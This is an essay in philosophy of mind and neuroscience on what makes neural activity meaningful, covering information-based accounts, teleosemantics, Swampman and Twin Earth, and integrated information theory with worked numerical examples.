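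All of this depends on which features the experimenter includes. In Pohl and colleagues' example, a brain response seems to represent the ripeness of apples because the experiment uses a variety that turns red as it ripens. If the experimenters switch to a variety that can be green when ripe, they may find that the response tracked colour, not ripeness.

The fourth dimension, functionality, is the only one that concerns how the brain itself uses a response. A response is functional if later processes get their information about the feature from it, and Pohl and colleagues insist that this relation is causal. The best evidence comes from changing the response while leaving the stimulus alone. In one experiment they cite, electrically stimulating neurons that respond best to motion in a certain direction biased monkeys' reports of what they saw towards that direction. Pohl and colleagues' evidence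 for orientation in the primary visual cortex is less direct. On trials where the stimulus had no orientation, random variations in the activity of single neurons predicted, better than chance, which orientation a monkey would report. This suggests that the neurons influenced the report, but some unrecorded activity could have influenced both.

Decoding mostly measures sensitivity, so it is a poor guide to where the brain represents something. By the data processing inequality, information about a stimulus can be lost but never gained along a causal chain. Anything a decoder can learn from the cortex about a picture of a face must therefore already have been available in the signals from the eye. Later areas usually have more specificity and invariance, so their cells respond to a face whatever its position or lighting. Decoding also doesn't show functionality, because activity can spill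 over into an area that plays no part in using the information. Nakai and Nishimoto's decoding accuracies for the cerebellum are compatible with the cerebellum using the information or with activity merely spilling over into it.

Functionality addresses part of Brette's complaint. If changing a neural response changes how the animal reacts to motion, the response matters to the animal as well as to the experimenter. But passing this test does not show that the animal experiences anything, since signals that regulate blood pressure could also pass it.

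Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, report that John Krakauer and William Ramsey accuse Pohl and colleagues of overstating how much the word "representation" helps to explain and predict. Pohl and colleagues say that they are not trying to settle what a representation is. They allow that representations can be inaccurate, as when someone who is bad at identifying trees takes another tree for a beech. They suggest that "beech" may still be the right content if tree species is the feature to which the person's neural state is most sensitive. Philosophers have found it very hard to turn this kind of suggestion into a theory.

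### Dretske's theory and the problem of error

The philosopher Fred Dretske made the most careful attempt to build a theory of content out of information. Shannon's measure gives an amount of information averaged over many signals, but Dretske wanted to say what a particular signal tells us. In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, he proposed that a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

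P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

Here *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The signal has to make it certain that *s* is *F*, and *k* alone must not. On this definition, a cell that is right on 90% of trials never carries the information that the edge is vertical, although it carries 0.53 bits of information in Shannon's sense.

Dretske had two reasons for requiring certainty. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough. One signal could then carry the information that the edge is vertical, and an independent signal the information that it is moving, but together they would not carry the information that it is vertical and moving, because the probability of both is only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Dretske also thought that a copy of a copy should carry whatever information the original carried, which a threshold of 0.9 would not guarantee. If a second cell copies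 the state of the first with 90% reliability, it correctly indicates the edge when both steps go right or both go wrong. The probability of that is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, which is below the threshold even though each step meets it.

He softened the requirement by holding normal conditions fixed. A fuel gauge reading "full" can carry the information that the tank is full as long as the wiring is sound, even though a broken wire could produce the same reading. This makes certainty easier to attain, but he then has to say which conditions count as normal.

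The larger difficulty is that information in this sense cannot be false. A signal carries the information that there is a horse in the field only if there is a horse in the field. But people often think there is a horse when there isn't. Suppose that a certain brain state occurs whenever I see a horse, and also when I see a cow on a dark night. We would like to say that the state means "horse" and that I am wrong about the cow. But since cows sometimes cause the state, the probability of a horse, given the state, is less than 1. The state makes certain only that there is either a horse or, on a dark night, a cow. If the state means whatever it makes certain, then it means that there is one or the other, and I was not wrong when I saw the cow.

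Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because every apparent error becomes a correct application of a longer, "either-or" content. Lowering the required probability does not solve it. The brain state correlates better with "horse or cow on a dark night" than with "horse", so if its content is whatever it correlates with best, its content is still the longer one. The same problem arises if its content is the feature to which it is most sensitive, provided that either-or features are allowed as candidates.

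Dretske answered in 1981 that a state acquires its content during a period of learning, when a teacher makes sure that only horses set it off. The state keeps that content afterward, even when something else sets it off by mistake. Jerry Fodor, who made the problem famous, objected that learning has no clear end. He also pointed out that a cow seen on a dark night during the learning period would have set off the state too. The teacher kept cows away, but this did not change what the state would respond to.

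Fodor proposed that some causes of a state depend on others. Cows on dark nights cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, since a person whose "horse" thoughts had nothing to do with horses would not have one on seeing a dim cow. But horses would still cause "horse" thoughts in someone who had learned to recognise cows in the dark. This gives the intuitive answer for horses, but its implication for the cell in the cat's cortex is less clear. The edge of a table, a painted stripe and the shadow of a glass slide all excite the cell by casting a line on the retina. If such lines stopped exciting the cell, none of these objects would excite it either. By Fodor's test, the cell's burst therefore seems to mean "line on the retina". It would then almost never be wrong about the world, because it would hardly be about the world outside the eye. Many philosophers, including Dretske in his later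 work, have instead based a state's meaning on the function it acquired through selection or learning.

### Maps, place cells and cheap similarity

Correspondence can also hold between whole structures. A road map works because its marks are arranged roughly as the towns are on the ground, not because the mark for each town lights up when the town is near. In general, one system is structurally similar to another if we can pair up their parts so that, whenever two parts of the first stand in a certain relation, their partners in the second stand in a corresponding relation.

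Place cells in the hippocampus, which O'Keefe and Dostrovsky discovered in 1971, seem to be a biological example of this correspondence. Each place cell fires mostly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, and researchers can work out where the animal is from the activity of the whole population. Cells for neighbouring places tend to fire close together in time, so their activity resembles the layout of the surroundings, although their physical arrangement in the tissue does not.

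A structural account is attractive because it allows a representation to be partly wrong. A map with two towns swapped is still a map of the district, and most of it may be right. The account also seems to answer Brette's complaint that codes cannot represent relations.

The standard objection is that structural similarity is far too easy to find. The mathematician Max Newman made this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Suppose three towns lie along a road, with A next to B and B next to C. If we say that the first of any three coins is "linked" to the second, and the second to the third, the coins have the same structure as the towns. "Linked" only names a list of pairs, but in logic a relation is just a list of pairs. With enough freedom to make up relations, any collection of objects has any structure that its number of members allows. Putnam used much the same freedom when he grouped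 the states of a rock so that it counted as running a program.

Even if the relation had to be a natural one, similarity would leave too many candidates for what is represented. The coins are just as similar to every other road with three towns, and the road is as similar to the coins as the coins are to the road. The appealing explanation of error is also incomplete, because a map with two towns swapped is an accurate map of some possible district. Something other than similarity must make it a bad map of this one.

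The usual fix is to count only relations that affect what the system does, which rules out the coins. Experiments suggest that the link between place cells and locations meets this condition, even when the cells fire while the animal is elsewhere. Pohl and colleagues describe a study in which stimulating place cells for locations associated with a reward, or with the start of a route, made animals behave as if they were at those locations when they were somewhere else. In another, researchers stimulated a reward pathway in a sleeping rat's brain each time a particular place cell fired spontaneously. After waking, the rat headed for that cell's location. These experiments are weaker evidence that animals use the relations among the cells. The animals could instead be using many separate links, one for each place, in which case structural similarity would explain little about what the cells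 mean.

### Twin Earth

Every version of the correspondence view implies that the meaning of a brain state depends partly on things outside the brain. Two cats could have brains in exactly the same state while one wears lenses that rotate the image by 90 degrees. The same cell would fire in both cats, but in response to a vertical line in one and a horizontal line in the other. If meaning is correspondence with lines in the world, the cell's firing means something different in each cat, even though their brains are in the same state.

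Someone might take this as a reason to reject the view. Putnam's best-known thought experiment, from his 1975 paper *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, suggests that we should accept it, at least for some contents. He asks us to imagine a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O. It has a different and complicated chemical formula, which he abbreviates to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, quenches thirst and falls as rain, and English speakers there call it "water". In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, a man called Oscar lives on Earth and an exact duplicate of him lives on Twin Earth. (We have to ignore the fact that Oscar's body is itself mostly water.)

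The argument then runs as follows:

1. Oscar and his twin are the same in every internal respect.
2. Oscar's word "water" refers to H₂O, and his twin's refers to XYZ.
3. What a word refers to depends on what it means.
4. So what a person means by a word is not settled by what is inside that person.

Critics mostly attack the second premise. One could say that in 1750 "water" applied to any clear, drinkable liquid that fills lakes, and so referred to both substances on both planets. Putnam thinks people had always meant *this* stuff, whatever it turned out to be, just as people before modern chemistry were sometimes wrong to call a yellow mineral "gold". I find that persuasive for words like "water" and "gold", but less so for "round" or "painful", where it is hard to think of a hidden nature that could differ between the planets.

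Putnam was writing about words, but other philosophers soon extended the argument to thoughts. When Oscar believes that water is wet, he has a belief about H₂O, and his twin has one about XYZ. Some philosophers respond by dividing content into a "narrow" part that the twins share and a "wide" part that depends on where they live.

This case is not an obvious problem for IIT, because the two men presumably have the same experience when they look at a lake. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi say that the meaning of an experience does not depend on the environment, so they would have to say that the lake means the same to both men. They can treat what the experience refers to as a separate matter, and Mayner, Juel and Tononi (2024), in *Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching*, accept that a percept can have a meaning without referring to anything in the environment. But IIT would still need to explain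 why Oscar's thoughts are about H₂O, since the experience he shares with his twin cannot be the reason.

Twin Earth doesn't clearly support correspondence either. If someone brought a glass of XYZ to Earth and Oscar called it "water", Putnam would say he was mistaken. But Oscar's brain responds to XYZ exactly as it does to H₂O, so a theory based only on what would trigger that response implies that his word means "H₂O or XYZ" and that he is right. If he is wrong, it is because he and the people who taught him the word had only ever dealt with H₂O.

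## Meaning as biological function

A theory that bases a brain state's meaning only on what would trigger the state has trouble explaining how the state could be wrong. Functions may help, because a thing can fail to perform its function. A pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Teleosemantics is the family of theories that use this feature of functions to explain meaning. On these theories, a state's meaning depends on the function that the state, or the system that produces or uses it, acquired through natural selection or learning.

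In his later work, Dretske came to hold that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. If evolution or early experience shaped a cell in the cat's cortex to fire because its firing indicated lines at a certain angle, a burst means that such a line is present. A burst that occurs without one is an error, not a correct signal of something more complicated.

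Most of these theories define functions historically, as the effects that past selection favoured. The heart's thumping noise, an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, is not a function because it did not help animals survive and reproduce. Content based on such functions depends on history but not on an observer, though Searle would disagree because he thinks all functions are relative to observers.

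### The frog and the pellet

A frog will snap at anything small, dark and moving. In a pond this is often food, but the frog will also snap at a dark pellet that an experimenter flicks past it. A signal from the frog's visual system triggers the snap. Whether the frog has made a mistake about the pellet depends on what that signal means, and the two best-known teleosemantic theories disagree about that.

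Ruth Millikan, one of the philosophers who founded teleosemantics, starts with the part of the animal that uses the signal. Her reasoning goes like this:

1. The visual system produces the signal, and the mechanism that controls the tongue uses it.
2. The tongue mechanism has the function of feeding the frog, because feeding frogs is what allowed earlier mechanisms of this type to spread.
3. When those earlier mechanisms succeeded in feeding a frog, the signal coincided with food within reach.
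4. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time.

On this view, the frog is wrong about the pellet. Millikan requires only that the signal coincided with food often enough for its users to benefit, whereas Dretske's 1981 definition of information required certainty. She treats communication between animals the same way. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, nearby beavers dive for cover. Since a needless dive uses little energy, the slap could mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, likewise holds that what a monkey's call means depends on how the monkeys that hear it behave.

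Karen Neander bases a signal's meaning on the part of the system that produces it. Selection can favour a detector for responding to something only if the detector responds to it. A frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, since a pellet that looks like a fly affects it just as a fly does. So selection favoured the system for producing its signal in response to small, dark, moving things, and the signal means "small, dark, moving thing". Detecting such things was useful because many of them were edible, but edibility is not part of the signal's meaning.

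Neander argues that the content concerns the object, not the light reaching the retina. The visual system also responds to patterns of light, so this argument might seem to imply that the content concerns the light. But according to Neander, the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

On Neander's view, the frog's visual system represents the pellet correctly, even though the pellet does not feed the frog. The system can still make errors, as when a frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand. The hand is not small, so the signal is a response to the wrong sort of thing.

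The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a species, the kimu, to show what he thinks is wrong with Millikan's approach. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climb keeps the kimu away from them. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "no snorf here". Yet a kimu with the mutation might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a group of them to look at a red flag.

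Millikan accepts this consequence. She argues that what a state represents need not be what causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never represent food as food, because it can't see nutritional value. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that the state means red. It also fits better with the science of vision, which generally assumes that the brain represents the visible surfaces of things before anything that lies behind them. But her theory covers only perception. Millikan points out that a thought about tomorrow, for example, is not caused by tomorrow.

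Neander's theory also gives a sensible answer for Hubel and Wiesel's cell. The cell responds to lines on the retina as a means of responding to boundaries between light and dark in the scene. The edge of the slide's shadow was such a boundary, so the burst was correct. Millikan's theory is harder to apply, because many parts of the brain use the cell's output for many purposes.

### How much history can settle

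Fodor objected that natural selection cannot determine what the frog's signal means. If all the flies in the frog's pond, and only the flies, were small, dark and moving, then snapping at flies and snapping at small, dark, moving things would have been equally good for frogs. Which of the two we call the function therefore seems to be up to us.

The usual answer is that selection is a causal process, and only some of a thing's properties help an animal survive. This explains why pumping is a function of the heart and thumping is not. It does not settle the frog's case, because frogs survived both by detecting small, dark, moving things and by swallowing nutritious ones. Millikan and Neander therefore each need an additional rule, Millikan's about users and Neander's about detectors. Other philosophers have proposed different contents for the frog's neural activity, including "fly" and "small,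 dark, moving frog food".

If only a philosopher's preference decided between these rules, content would depend on an observer. But the contents they assign may explain different things. The signal's connection with small, dark, moving things explains how the frog aims its tongue, while its connection with food explains why frogs have the signal at all. Both connections exist whether or not anyone studies frogs, but it is less clear that either is *the* meaning of the signal.

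Nicholas Shea puts explanation at the centre of his account, which he set out in a 2018 book. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he looks for three features in a system that has representations:

- It produces an outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions.
- Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised that outcome. (Shea also allows for systems that somebody designed.)
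- It produces the outcome by means of internal parts that have useful relations to the environment, such as correlations or structural similarities.

On this view, an internal state gets its content from the relations that explain how the system succeeds. For example, a rat may learn to reach food from many starting points. If the activity of its place cells correlates with its location, that correlation helps explain why the rat reaches the food, so the activity represents location. The same content explains why the rat goes wrong when experimenters stimulate the cells for another location.

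Shea's account does not require a brain to divide neatly into parts that produce signals and parts that use them, which is an advantage for anything as interconnected as the cortex. But its threshold for representation is low. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails the robustness test. One that also closes them when the light changes just passes, so it could have representations if it met the other conditions.

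### Swampman

If content depends on history, two physically identical brains can have different contents, or one of them can have none. The philosopher Donald Davidson described an extreme case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house, greets his friends and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference.

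Teleosemantics, in its usual form, has to conclude that Swampman has no beliefs, desires or perceptions when he first appears:

1. A brain state has content only if it, or the system that produces or uses it, has a suitable function.
2. Such functions come only from past selection or learning.
3. Swampman has no past, so nothing in him has a function.
4. So none of his brain states has any content.

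Davidson reached a similar verdict for a different reason. He thought that Swampman could not recognise his friends, or mean anything by the sounds he makes, because he had never interacted with the world. Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey of philosophers who want a naturalistic account of the mind, in which this case was the main obstacle to their accepting teleosemantics.

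The verdict is easier to accept for thoughts about particular people. Swampman cannot remember Davidson's wedding, because he was not there. Millikan, in *On Swampkinds* (1996), goes further and argues that nothing about Swampman determines what any of his thoughts refer to. Suppose he is in the brain state that would have been Davidson's thought of his wife. Seeing her would trigger that state, but this is not enough to make the state about her, because seeing her sister in the garden might trigger it too, and so might seeing a lookalike in Australia, if Swampman ever went there. To count these as mistakes, we would have to say under what conditions his powers of recognition work normally, and Millikan argues that only a history could determine those conditions.

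Millikan also denies that the science of human psychology applies to Swampman. Psychologists can generalize from a few people to the rest because humans inherit their genes from a common pool, whereas Swampman resembles us only by accident. She writes that making "good cannibal soup" is as much a function of his brain as thinking is, because his organs work properly or improperly only relative to an observer's interests. Searle holds the same view of everyone's organs.

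Other replies try to explain the intuition away. In nature, anything that looks intricately organised for some purpose has come about through selection, so we attribute functions to such things out of habit. Neander thinks this habit misleads us in imaginary cases without selection. Dretske gave the example of a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a duplicate of his old car, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we are inclined to call it broken.

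Millikan and Neander also compare Swampman's states to XYZ, the liquid on Twin Earth that looks like water but isn't. If thoughts are by nature products of selection, then states without that history are not thoughts, however much they resemble them. David Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says that teleosemantics is a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, which contains no Swampmen. This seems to give up too much, because if there could be thoughts without selection, then selection does not seem to be what makes something a thought.

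Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining function differently. Bence Nanay proposes that a trait's function is whatever effect *would* contribute to the organism's fitness, so Swampman has functions immediately. On Shea's account, Swampman would begin to acquire functions once his behaviour had helped to keep him alive.

Consciousness makes the case much harder for those who keep the historical definition. Many philosophers think a person's experience at a given moment depends only on their physical state at that moment. If they are right, Swampman has an experience of red when he looks at a tomato, as Davidson would have. It presumably seems to him that something is red, and this experience has content.

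Dretske held that Swampman is not conscious, which implies that whether somebody is in pain now can depend on what happened before they were born. Neander and Papineau instead deny that consciousness requires states with content, so they have to say that an experience of red can occur without representing anything as red. IIT avoids both consequences because it allows history to shape meaning only through the present structure of the brain. Swampman's brain has the same structure as Davidson's, so according to IIT his experience would have the same meaning.

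### Dennett's two-bitser

Daniel Dennett agrees that content depends on function, but he doubts that there is always a fact about what something's function is. His example in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" is the "two-bitser", the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A genuine quarter puts it into a state Dennett calls Q. Some metal slugs do too, and we say the device has made a mistake.

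Suppose someone ships the device to Panama and installs it in a machine that takes quarter-balboas. These coins have a different design from US quarters, but the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition. State Q now means that a quarter-balboa is in the slot, and a US quarter counts as a slug, although nothing inside the device has changed. In Dennett's view, only the intentions of the people who design, own and use the device can make state Q correct for one kind of coin and mistaken for the other.

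Dennett applies the same rules to human thoughts as to the drinks machine, although most people would accept them only for the machine. Following the biologist Richard Dawkins, he regards organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, so that our intentionality comes from the process that designed us, as the two-bitser's comes from its designers. On this view, working out what a thought means is like working out what an organ is for. Where the evidence supports more than one answer, he concludes, "there is no fact of the matter". In *Postscript, 1994*, he recalls his surprise that philosophers dismissed the idea as too radical when the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

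Dennett also gives a human example. The members of an imaginary tribe use the word "glug" for an explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. When visitors show them acetylene, the members call it "glug" too. They are wrong if "glug" means methane but right if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. They know no chemistry, and nothing in their past behaviour favours either reading. Dennett doubts there is any further fact about what they meant.

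He is probably right about "glug", but the word certainly does not mean "rock". A word or signal can have a meaning even if that meaning is imprecise at the edges. Bergman, a defender of teleosemantics, compares the uncertainty about the frog's signal to ordinary vagueness.

The comparison with the two-bitser is also weaker than it looks. The device's state means something different in Panama because people there use it for a different purpose. Natural selection has no purposes and doesn't interpret anything. If it gave our thoughts their meaning, that meaning depends on something outside us, but not on an observer.

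Dennett's challenge to anyone who wants a more original kind of meaning is harder to answer. He asks what determines exactly what a thought means if neither the brain's physical state nor its history does. One possible answer is the thinker's conscious experience, but most teleosemanticists cannot give that answer because they try to explain content without relying on consciousness.

### Meaning for the system itself

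Because teleosemantics does not rely on consciousness, the frog's signal can have content even if frogs feel nothing. On Millikan's theory, arguably every living thing has representations. The philosopher Tyler Burge objects that attributing representations to plants and bacteria explains nothing. Searle objected more fundamentally that a state cannot be about anything unless its owner could become aware of it. Millikan compares this objection to nineteenth-century resistance to the idea of unconscious thought. She sees no reason to withhold the word "intentional" from a state that, apart from consciousness, relates to the world exactly as a conscious thought does.

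Even so, a frog has no access to the ancestral meals that supposedly give its signal a meaning, so it is natural to look for meaning that depends on what matters to the frog now. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. They measure it by scrambling the correlation between the system and its environment and calculating how much worse the system does.

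They give three informal examples. Moving rocks to different fields would have almost no effect on how many survive for a year. Moving hurricanes, which depend on a constant flow of energy, to other warm seas would also have little effect on how many survive for an hour. But birds that had stored food in a forest would be more likely to die if they were moved to a different one, because their memories would no longer match the locations of the food. The birds' memories therefore contain semantic information.

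The formal definition begins with I(X; Y), the Shannon information that the system's initial state X carries about the environment's initial state Y. Kolchinsky and Wolpert then need a measure of how well the system is holding together, which they call its viability, V. They use the negative of the system's entropy at some later time. The atoms of a living bacterium could be arranged in vastly more ways that are not a living bacterium, so a system whose state has become very uncertain is unlikely still to be alive. The value of the information is the viability lost when all of the correlation is scrambled:

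ΔV = V(actual) − V(fully scrambled).

This shows how much the information matters, but not which part of it matters. A system might have one useful bit about where its food is and 1,000 useless bits about other things. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also consider partial scramblings, which put some states of the environment into groups and remove the system's ability to tell the members of a group apart. The amount of semantic information is

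the smallest I(X; Y) that any scrambling leaves, provided that V(scrambled) = V(actual).

In their worked example, an agent lives in a row of five locations and always starts at the middle one, location 3. Food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent has a "target", which initially matches the food's location, so the agent starts with log₂ 5 (about 2.32) bits of information about where the food is. At each step it moves towards its target, and it eats if it comes within one location of the food. If it goes too long without eating, it dies.

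When the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without going anywhere, so it makes no difference which of the three it is. Scrambling can put these locations into one group without any loss of viability. What remains is the information that the food is at 1, in the middle group or at 5, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5:

1/5 × log₂ 5 + 3/5 × log₂ (5/3) + 1/5 × log₂ 5 ≈ 0.46 + 0.44 + 0.46 ≈ 1.37 bits.

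About 59% of the original information is therefore semantic, and the other 0.95 bits are meaningless to the agent. If the target were unrelated to the food, the agent would miss its meal in 6 of the 25 equally likely combinations of target and food, and viability would fall by about 22.1 bits.

The method also assigns each state a content, namely the probabilities it gives for the environment once the meaningless correlations are removed. A target of 1 means that the food is at location 1. Targets of 2, 3 and 4 all mean that the food is equally likely to be at any of those three locations.

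This account is an attractive way to separate information that matters to a system from information that is merely present in it, but it works less well for error. If the agent's target were wrong one time in ten, its content would normally just become less certain, with some probability on the other locations. No particular state would be false, which is a statistical form of the disjunction problem. The amount of semantic information also includes harmful information. A mutant bacterium that detected food and swam away from it would have semantic information, although the value of that information would be negative.

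Kolchinsky and Wolpert reject teleosemantics partly because it makes meaning depend on the past. Their own measure depends on the environment, so it does not fix content internally either. If accidents like the one that created Swampman happened in many random places, the replicas' brains would at first be uncorrelated with their surroundings and so have no semantic information about them. They would begin to acquire some as soon as they looked around and avoided dangers such as traffic.

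The scientist chooses the measure of viability, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit, and also chooses the boundary of the system and the period of time. A bird's memory of its food stores might contribute nothing to its survival over the next minute but a great deal over the winter. Once someone has made these choices, the result is a matter of fact. But meaning supposed to exist for the bird should not depend on which period a scientist finds interesting. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary and the period that give the most semantic information. This rule is objective, but it leaves open why the bird's own meanings should follow it.

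### Sense-making and anticipation

Enactivism, an approach that Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson helped to develop, also starts from the fact that living things maintain themselves. Enactivists say that a bacterium swimming towards sugar is engaged in "sense-making", because its own needs make some features of its surroundings good or bad for it. Sugar, for example, is food only because some organisms can live on it. Enactivists would resist Kolchinsky and Wolpert's account of meaning as an amount of correlation that the bacterium carries, because they think meaning arises in the organism's activity.

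Mark Bickhard, who with Mirski criticised neural codes for needing an interpreter, thinks that representation begins with anticipation. On this view, the frog's signal indicates that snapping now would lead to eating. If the frog snaps and gets a pellet, the anticipation is false, and the frog may be able to detect this from what happens in its mouth and learn from it. Millikan's theory also counts the snap as a mistake, but it judges the snap by the history of frogs rather than by what this frog anticipates.

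Bickhard also bases functions on what currently keeps an organism alive, so Swampman would have them from the start. His account has difficulty getting from anticipations to content about things in the world. The frog's anticipation that snapping will lead to eating concerns its own actions, whereas the cat's cell seems to relate to a line. Bickhard answers that an animal can represent an object through a stable web of anticipations about what would happen if the animal moved, touched the object or looked again. This is plausible for a toy block that a child can pick up and turn over, but it is much less clear how it would work for a single burst in the visual cortex.

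All of these approaches describe meaning for the system itself, or from its own perspective. Searle and the proponents of IIT can object that the system has no perspective in the ordinary sense, because none of the definitions mentions experience. Kolchinsky and Wolpert intend their definition to apply to any physical system, and a robot that finds its own charging points could satisfy it. Saying that a charging point matters to the robot may mean only that the robot would stop working without it. Some enactivists would reply that sense-making in living things already involves a little feeling, but that claim needs a separate argument, since staying alive and feeling something appear to be different.

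Something can be good or bad, in an uncontroversial sense, for a system that feels nothing. Drought, for example, is bad for a tree whether or not anyone thinks so. If this is enough for meaning, a system can have meaning of its own without being conscious, but it can't if the subject has to experience the meaning.

The choice between teleosemantics and IIT is partly about how to use the word "meaning", but it also affects which neural activity counts as meaningful. Most versions of teleosemantics imply that the burst in Hubel and Wiesel's anaesthetised cat had its usual content, because selection and early experience had given the cell its function. They also imply that if lightning had assembled an exact duplicate of a waking cat and the duplicate had looked at the same line, its burst would have meant nothing. IIT implies the opposite in both cases.

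## Integrated information theory: meaning as cause-effect structure

Accounts based on correspondence or function explain the meaning of neural firing by relating it to something beyond the brain's present state, such as the environment or the past. IIT's proponents instead start with what experience is like and ask what a physical system must be like to account for it. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023) give the fullest statement of the theory and its mathematics in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*.

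### From experience to physical requirements

Albantakis and colleagues start from the claim that experience exists, which they regard as beyond doubt because doubting it would itself be an experience. Their example of an experience is that of someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, a bed and their own body. They list five properties that they think every conceivable experience has, and turn each into a requirement on the physical system behind the experience. They take physical existence to mean causal power, so the parts of the system must be able to affect and be affected.

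| Property of every experience | In the example | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself | The room appears to the person waking, not to anyone else | It has causes and effects within itself |
| Information: it is specific | It is this scene, not a scene in general | Its present state picks out one particular cause and effect |
| Integration: it is unitary | The left side is not a separate experience from the right | It does this as a whole, so that dividing it makes a difference |
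| Exclusion: it is definite | It includes the wall in front but not the wall behind | It consists of a definite set of units |
| Composition: it has structure | The body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Its parts have their own causes and effects, which can overlap |

IIT counts a property as essential only if no experience could lack it. Albantakis and colleagues leave out space, time, mood and the sense of self because they think we can conceive of experiences without them. People may even have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. They also leave out intentionality, because experiences usually refer to something beyond the subject but need not. IIT therefore doesn't treat aboutness, which other theories set out to explain, as essential to experience, and it has to define meaning as something other than aboutness.

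The physical requirements do not follow logically from the properties of experience. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from one to the other an "inference to a good explanation". They also hold that the requirements are jointly sufficient for consciousness, because they think experience has no further essential properties. This claim is bold because even if every experience is unified, it does not follow that everything with the right kind of causal unity has an experience.

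### Two units that copy each other

Suppose a system has two units, A and B, each either on or off. At each step, A has a 0.9 probability of copying B's previous state, and B copies A in the same way. Both units are now on.

The calculation starts with transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state from every state in which an experimenter could put the system. From the present state, the probability that both units will be on next is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The probability is 0.09 that only A will be on, 0.09 that only B will be on, and 0.01 that both will be off. If the pair belonged to a larger network, IIT would treat the other units as background conditions and count only the effects A and B have on themselves and each other.

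The next quantity is intrinsic information, which measures how strongly the present state favours a particular next state:

p(next | now) × log₂ [p(next | now) / p(next)].

Here p(next) is the average probability of that next state when all four present states are equally likely, which for this system is 0.25. The logarithm measures how far the present state raises the probability above chance. The factor in front of it lowers the result when the system might well end up in some other state. For the state in which both units are on,

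0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.25) ≈ 0.81 × 1.696 ≈ 1.37.

Albantakis and colleagues call the unit of measurement an "ibit", because weighting by a probability makes it different from an ordinary bit. The other three next states give negative values, so IIT takes "both on" to be the effect that the pair specifies. By symmetry, the pair also specifies "both on" as its cause, again with a value of 1.37. Since each unit makes a mistake one time in ten, "both on" may not be the state that came before. IIT defines causes and effects as the states that a system's present state specifies, whether or not they occur.

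To find out whether the pair does this as a whole, we cut a connection and put random noise in its place. With the connection from A to B cut, B will be on next with a probability of 0.5, while A will still be on with a probability of 0.9. The probability that both will be on falls to 0.45, and the loss is

0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.45) ≈ 0.81 × 0.848 ≈ 0.69.

If we cut both connections, the probability falls to 0.25 and the loss is the full 1.37.

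IIT measures a system's integration by the loss from the cut that damages it least. To compare cuts fairly, the theory divides each loss by the number of connections that the cut could affect. Without this step, the least damaging cut would often be one that splits off a single unit, even in a system with an obvious weak link between two large halves. Here the cuts tie, because 0.69 divided by 1 and 1.37 divided by 2 both come to 0.69. IIT breaks ties by choosing the cut with the larger undivided loss, so the system integrated information, written φₛ, is 1.37. *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (Tanabe, 2026) shows that the tie occurs whenever the copying is better than chance and less than perfect.

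The tie rule doubles the pair's score, and the reason for it is not very convincing. Albantakis and colleagues look for the weakest cut because "nothing exists more than the least it exists", but they settle ties by the opposite principle, that what exists is what exists the most. They acknowledge that how to treat ties remains an open question.

If B did not affect A, cutting the connection from B to A would make no difference, and φₛ would be zero. This is why the one-way photodiode no longer counts as conscious.

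The last step in finding the system is to compare the candidate set of units with every other set that overlaps with it. Neither A nor B affects itself, so each scores zero on its own and the pair is a complex. In a three-unit network in the 2023 paper, one pair scores 0.17, all three units together score 0.13, and one unit of the pair scores 0.04 on its own. The pair scores highest, so it is the complex, and the third unit is excluded even though it interacts with the other two.

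### Distinctions, relations and Φ

A complex's φₛ measures how unified the complex is, but not what its experience is like. IIT describes the experience by the causes and effects of every part of the complex, including single units, pairs and larger groups.

In the example, A is on, which raises the probability that B will be on next from 0.5 to 0.9. The value of this effect is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.76. A being on is also evidence that B was on a moment ago, and this cause has the same value. A, its cause and its effect form one distinction, whose value in IIT is the smaller of the cause and effect values. B forms another distinction, whose cause and effect are both "A on".

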